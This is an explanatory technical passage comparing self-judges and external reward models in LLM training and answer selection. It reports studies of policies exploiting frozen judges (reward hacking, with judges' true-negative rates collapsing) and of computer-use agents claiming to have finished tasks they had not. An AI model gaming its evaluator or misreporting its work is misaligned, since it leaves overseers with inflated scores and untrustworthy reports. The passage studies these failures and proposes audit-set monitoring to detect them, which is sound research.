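Freezing the judge prevents training from changing it, but the policy can still exploit it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how much this happens with different judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the reward was based on a frozen judge's preference for "Yes" over "No". For each of 12 policy-judge pairs, Wang set the judge's threshold to give a TPR of 80% at the start, then tracked its TNR.

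These are the results for the smaller policy. The final TNR is an average over steps 101 to 150, and accuracy comes from 200 test problems:

| Judge | Initial AUROC | TNR | Policy's accuracy by step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 84% → 53% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 74% → 14% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 72% → 24% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 73% → 11% | 33% → 21% |
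| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 55% → 9% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 57% → 1% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 55% → 1% | 33% → 9% |

The errors are ordinary. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted, every step is correct except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

Wang measures how badly a judge was fooled as the share of its starting TNR that it lost. Across the 12 pairings, this share had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial AUROC, so judges that started out more accurate tended to lose less. The 95% interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14), and it probably understates the uncertainty because the pairings share judges and policies. Wang also couldn't statistically separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of its lead over the policy. Accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation, since Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B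 and OLMo-2-7B started with nearly the same AUROC (0.829 to 0.844) but ended with TNRs from 11% to 24%.

The setting also favoured exploitation, because the judges gave single-token verdicts without reasoning and training didn't penalise drift from the starting policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and no run shared weights between judge and policy, so the study doesn't directly compare frozen judges with self-judges.

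None of the 12 pairings raised average test accuracy by more than four points at any checkpoint. The larger policy gained 5.4 points when the answer key provided the reward, so its lack of progress with the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller policy didn't detectably improve even with the answer key.

A frozen judge can do better if it is accurate enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a calibrated 27-billion-parameter judge with an AUROC of 0.956, and their policy improved almost as much as it did with an answer key. This fits Wang's correlation, although the policy and the problems were different.

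Even a good frozen judge can become less accurate as the policy changes. In Chen and Pan's image experiments, the judge's rank correlation with a panel of external judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and less each time. They got better results by freezing the judge after a short warm-up and having the external panel score one image in sixteen. The resulting policy did better than one trained with an external judge scoring every image.

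### Self-judging on open-ended tasks

The strongest evidence for self-judging comes from tasks without a single correct answer. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with its own rubric, and the judge answered "True" or "False" for each criterion. The self-judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, so training couldn't change it.

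The method also estimates which parts of a response influenced the verdict by calculating how sensitive the verdict's log-probability is to each token. It then divides the reward among the tokens accordingly. Two responses that satisfy the same criterion can therefore earn the same total reward for different passages.

These are the scores after training with each judge:

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Mean |
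|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Self-judge (1.5B) | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

The self-judge's mean is only 0.7 points below that of a judge 20 times its size. In *Soft-SVeRL*, by contrast, a frozen copy of the policy produced no improvement, while larger judges added about ten points.

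The rubrics may be part of the reason, because checking for one specific statement is easier than deciding whether a whole answer is good. The measurements also differ, since the Cohere team tested responses with fixed rules, while Zhang and colleagues had another language model grade them against rubrics. If the self-judge and the grading model both accept a false claim, the latter method counts it as an improvement. A second grading model from another developer also gave higher scores with the self-judge. This rules out a quirk of one grader, but the models could still share the same mistakes.

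One reported test of this kind of training used GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions with known answers. A policy trained on the RaR-Science rubrics scored 26.1%, where guessing would score 25%. The training may well have made responses more complete and better organised, but there is little evidence that it made them more correct.

### What to monitor

The most useful safeguard is a labelled audit set kept out of training. At regular checkpoints, the current policy answers the audit questions, the judge evaluates those answers, and the developers compare both the answers and the verdicts with the answer key. The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy is the gap p − b discussed earlier. In the first Gemma run, this gap grew from 41 to 58 points.

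A few hundred questions are enough to detect a change that large. With 256 answers and the starting rates in that run, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 6 points either way. About 1,000 answers would halve that margin.

The gap can also stay constant while the judge gets worse. Suppose half the answers are correct, TPR is 100% and TNR is 80%. The judge accepts 60% of answers, 10 points more than are correct. If TPR falls to 80% and TNR to 60%, it still accepts 60%. The audit should therefore also record TPR and TNR.

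Two further checks, which swap early and late checkpoints as in the test for distribution shift, help to identify the cause of a growing gap:

| Acceptance rate | Accuracy on the audit set | Further check | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises by a similar amount | TNR is steady in both | The answers are improving |
| Rises | Flat or falling | The current judge accepts more of the old wrong answers | The judge has become more lenient |
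| Rises | Flat or falling | The original judge accepts more of the new wrong answers | The errors have become more convincing |

The last two can happen together, as they did in the image experiments.

The acceptance rate needs no labels, so developers can track it at every step. A sudden jump is a reason to run the audit early. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports such a jump in a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority vote. The model's test accuracy on a set of competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did with an answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting distribution. By then it was giving nearly the same final answer to every question.

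Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small labelled set to decide when to stop training, which would have kept the model near its peak accuracy. Developers should then measure the final accuracy on questions outside that set.

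## Choosing between a self-judge, an external model and both

The harm from a judge's mistakes depends on how the system uses its verdicts. When the policy revises rejected answers, a wrong answer that the judge accepts only misses the chance of a successful revision, but when the policy keeps sampling until the judge accepts, any wrong answer it accepts becomes the final answer. With the MATH figures from Xiong and colleagues, a different choice of judge works best for each use. Their paper gives the accuracies before and after revision, and the shares of answers that revision corrected and made wrong. The shares of answers caught and wrongly rejected, the estimates based on them and all the resampling figures are new calculations.

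As in the earlier comparison, the external ORM judges the original Llama-3-SFT policy, and the self-judge judges the new policy that shares its weights.

### Revising rejected answers

Let b be the share of first attempts that are correct. Let f be the share of rejected wrong answers that the revision fixes, and h the share of rejected correct answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = b + (1-b)\cdot\text{TNR}\cdot f - b\,(1-\text{TPR})\cdot h$$

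The middle term counts the mistakes that the judge catches and the policy fixes. The last term counts the correct answers that the judge rejects and the policy then ruins. Each figure below is a percentage of all problems:

| | External ORM | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts correct | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Wrong answers caught | 56.4 | 48.1 |
| Caught and fixed | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Correct answers rejected | 12.0 | 11.1 |
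| Rejected and spoiled | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Final accuracy | 39.2 | 40.3 |

The self-judge catches far fewer mistakes, but its policy fixes about 15.0% of those it catches, compared with 13.3% for the original policy. The self-judge's policy had trained on revisions, while the original was only prompted to revise. The self-judging system's overall lead comes mostly from its first attempts, which score 0.9 points higher, and not from better judging. The remaining 0.2 points are too little to mean much.

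With perfect verdicts, the new policy would reach 46.8%, which is 6.5 points higher than it reaches now. In this use, the self-judge lowers the result more by sending correct answers back for revision (4.0 points) than by accepting wrong ones (2.5 points).

This suggests a different threshold. If an answer has probability p of being correct, revising it helps on average only when (1 − p)·f is greater than p·h, or

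$$p < \frac{f}{f+h}$$

With f at 15% and h at 36%, the policy should revise only answers with less than a 29% chance of being correct. A self-judge that samples its verdict, like this one, can't apply such a threshold. The formula assumes that all answers are equally easy to fix or spoil, so developers should check the threshold on validation problems.

Xiong's team didn't try the ORM with the new policy. If the ORM stayed as accurate with that policy, and the policy fixed and spoiled the same shares of rejected answers, final accuracy would be about 41.0%. That is 0.7 points above the self-judge, a small gain for running a second 8-billion-parameter model.

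### Sampling until the judge accepts

When the policy can keep trying, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct, as Lu and colleagues point out in deriving verifier gain. For the ORM, this share is

$$\frac{0.362 \times 0.669}{0.362 \times 0.669 + 0.638 \times 0.116} = 76.6\%$$

The same calculation gives 63.6% for the self-judge. The ORM's lead is now 13 points, because it accepts about half as many wrong answers.

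The ORM is also stricter, so it needs more attempts: 3.2 on average, compared with 2.5 for the self-judge. If the system gives up after a fixed number, these are the percentages of problems that end with an accepted, correct answer:

| Attempts allowed | External ORM | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| 4 | 59.8 | 55.8 |
| 16 | 76.4 | 63.6 |

The ORM moves ahead at three attempts.

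These estimates pool easy and hard problems, so they wrongly assume that every new attempt has the same 36.2% chance of success. Even with perfect verdicts, the original policy fixed only 13.8% of its wrong answers. Revising an answer isn't the same as starting afresh, but the gap is probably due largely to wrong answers coming mostly from hard problems.

Suppose that 40% of problems are easy and that both policies solve 80% of them. Their overall accuracies then imply that the original policy solves 7% of the hard problems and the new policy 8.5%. If each judge is equally accurate on easy and hard problems, unlimited resampling now gives 56.5% accuracy with the ORM and 49.9% with the self-judge. This is half the ORM's earlier lead. If some of the ORM's accuracy comes from recognising hard problems, its real lead is smaller still.

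Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same difficulty in programming. They used a short set of unit tests as the judge and a longer set to find which accepted programs were wrong. Problems that need more attempts tend to be harder, so a program that passes only after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some weak models it was zero, meaning it was better not to answer.

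Based on the pooled figures, using the answers the ORM accepts has a net benefit as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than 3.3 times the benefit of a correct one. For the self-judge, the limit is 1.7 times.

### What each judge costs

At two bytes per parameter, an external ORM with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes of memory that a self-judge doesn't need. The extra memory matters less when several policies share one ORM.

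A self-judge that gives a one-word verdict immediately after its answer needs less computation than an ORM, because the model has already processed the answer. A self-judge that writes out its check loses this advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained writes checks about a quarter as long as its solutions, so checking 16 solutions takes about as many tokens as writing four more. A fair comparison would therefore use a majority vote over 20 samples instead of the 16 they used.

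In measured time, choosing among samples with the self-judge was faster than with an external 8-billion-parameter reward model, and only slightly slower than a plain vote. Serving one model instead of two avoids some overhead that token counts don't include.

A self-judge can also save tokens by stopping early. Xiong's team reached 42.8% on MATH with an average of 26.4 samples per problem by combining self-correction with a majority vote, while a vote over 64 independent samples reached 40.4%. Part of that gain may come from the trained policy's better first attempts. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers learned to abstain when unsure and then try again. It solved 90.30% of MATH problems with an average of 1.43 queries, compared with 91.05% for a vote over 16 samples from a model trained without the penalty.

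However, the average number of attempts underestimates the compute that resampling uses. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that models write longer outputs for problems they rarely solve, and those problems use up the extra attempts.

Both judges can initially learn from the same labelled answers, so neither needs extra labelling. If the policy is still being trained, developers can train the self-judge with it and avoid a separate training run. Once the policy is finished, an outcome reward model is easier to maintain because developers can retrain it without changing the policy's answers. Retraining a self-judge that shares weights with the policy can change those answers, so developers have to test the policy again.

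### Using the self-judge first

A *cascade* runs a cheap judge on every answer and sends only some of them to an expensive one. If the cheap judge costs c₁ per answer, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e goes on to the second judge, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose a cheaper judge checks every answer at a cost of c₁ each, and a fraction e of the answers also goes to an expensive judge at a cost of c₂ each. This costs less than using the expensive judge on every answer only if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂. With a self-judge that gives a one-word verdict, c₁ is almost zero, so sending on a quarter of the answers would save nearly three-quarters of the cost.

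*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) measured this trade-off with two external reward models, of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model alone was 80.03% accurate, and the larger was 81.77% accurate. Sending 25.3% of cases to the larger model raised accuracy to 81.49% and used 52.5% less compute than running the larger model alone. With another pair, of 2 and 3 billion parameters, both models took the same time to run, so running the smaller one first could not save any time.

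The simplest signal of a self-judge's doubt is the probability it gives to "Yes". *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a cascade that uses this probability to decide when to call a stronger model, with a threshold chosen on training data and fixed for the test. Choosing the threshold on the test cases makes a cascade look better than it is. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a study of judges that check claims against retrieved documents, this raised balanced accuracy from 74.10% to 75.82%. Another setting of that study's cascade sent 64.8% of claims to the expensive model and cost $6.43 instead of $8.93, with about the same accuracy.

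An external model is sometimes a better choice than a self-judge. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's verdicts on its own answers with verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter one. Each of the larger model's verdicts cost more, but it generally gave better value, particularly on easier questions.

Whether a stronger judge helps also depends on why the reward model is uncertain. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, distinguish close calls from unfamiliar cases. A stronger judge can't add much when two responses are about equally good, but it often can when they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Their reward model estimates how far each case is from its training data, and the most distant cases go to a reasoning model. This improved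 accuracy more than sending the same number of cases at random. A self-judge's probability of "Yes" doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

No cascade of this sort catches a wrong answer that the first judge confidently accepts. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often judges accept wrong answers when an external model checks a cheap policy and a stronger model replaces the rejected answers. On hard MATH problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong. Those figures imply that it rejected about 15% of the correct answers, so many of the replacements were unnecessary.

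During repeated fine-tuning of the policy on corrected answers, the judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain. Anyone running a cascade therefore needs to check some of the *accepted* answers against a trusted answer key.

When the policy samples until acceptance, it may be better to send the external judge the accepted answers instead of the doubtful ones, because the harm comes from accepting wrong answers. With Xiong's self-judge, the ORM would have to score only 41% of the answers. The next two percentages assume that the ORM is as accurate on the new policy as on the original. If the two judges' errors were independent, 91% of the answers that both accept would be correct. If the self-judge accepted everything the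 ORM accepts, 77% would be correct, the same as with the ORM alone, and the only benefit of the self-judge would be that the ORM has fewer answers to score. Which percentage is closer to the truth depends on how many mistakes the judges share.

### Asking several judges

The largest test of combined judges comes from computer use, where AI agents do tasks by clicking and typing. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 recordings of agents working on websites, phones and desktop computers. People labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and 27 models then judged each one from the written record and the last five screenshots.

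The three most accurate judges, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were each right about 89.5% of the time. A majority vote among them beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost, because they tended to fail on the same recordings, typically ones where the agent said it had finished a task when it hadn't. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 97% of the time.

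Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, because judges from different model families agreed with each other almost as much as judges from the same family. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.709 across families and 0.731 within them. These figures don't contradict the finding that models judge other families' answers better than their own. They measure agreement between judges, not how a judge's relationship to the policy affects its accuracy.

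The study also reports that at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. With only two possible verdicts, such a high figure is nearly guaranteed, since a pool containing one judge that always accepts and one that always rejects would score 100%. The figure doesn't show how much accuracy the pool could add in practice, because it is hard to know which judge to believe.

Agreement between judges was more useful for building a training set, where the team could discard disputed cases. They kept only recordings with nearly unanimous verdicts, about 85% of the total, and used them to train a 9-billion-parameter judge. The small judge was right 86.1% of the time and cost $1.36 to run on the whole benchmark, compared with 89.7% and $86.04 for Claude Opus 4.8. The team estimated that a modest reinforcement learning run with 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with the small judge and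 $4,000 with Opus.

The cheap judge trails Opus by more on difficult recordings than it does overall. On 284 especially difficult ones, it scored 60.2% and Opus scored 69.7%. About 70% of those recordings were failures, so always answering "failure" would have done about as well as Opus. If all the labelling judges make the same mistake, it passes the agreement filter and the new judge learns it as correct.

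### A short guide

| Situation | Judge to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy revises rejected answers | Self-judge | Whether a stricter test for sending answers back spoils fewer correct ones |
| The policy samples until the judge accepts, with three or more attempts | External ORM | Accuracy on hard problems separately |
| The policy is still training against an answer key | Self-judge trained on current answers | Whether it beats a plain vote that uses as many tokens |
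| The policy is finished, or several policies share a judge | External ORM | Accuracy on each policy's answers |
| The external judge is too expensive to run on everything | Self-judge first, then the external judge | A labelled sample of the answers that the self-judge accepts |
| Verdicts will become training labels, and there is no answer key | Several strong judges, keeping only cases where they agree | A labelled sample of the agreed cases |
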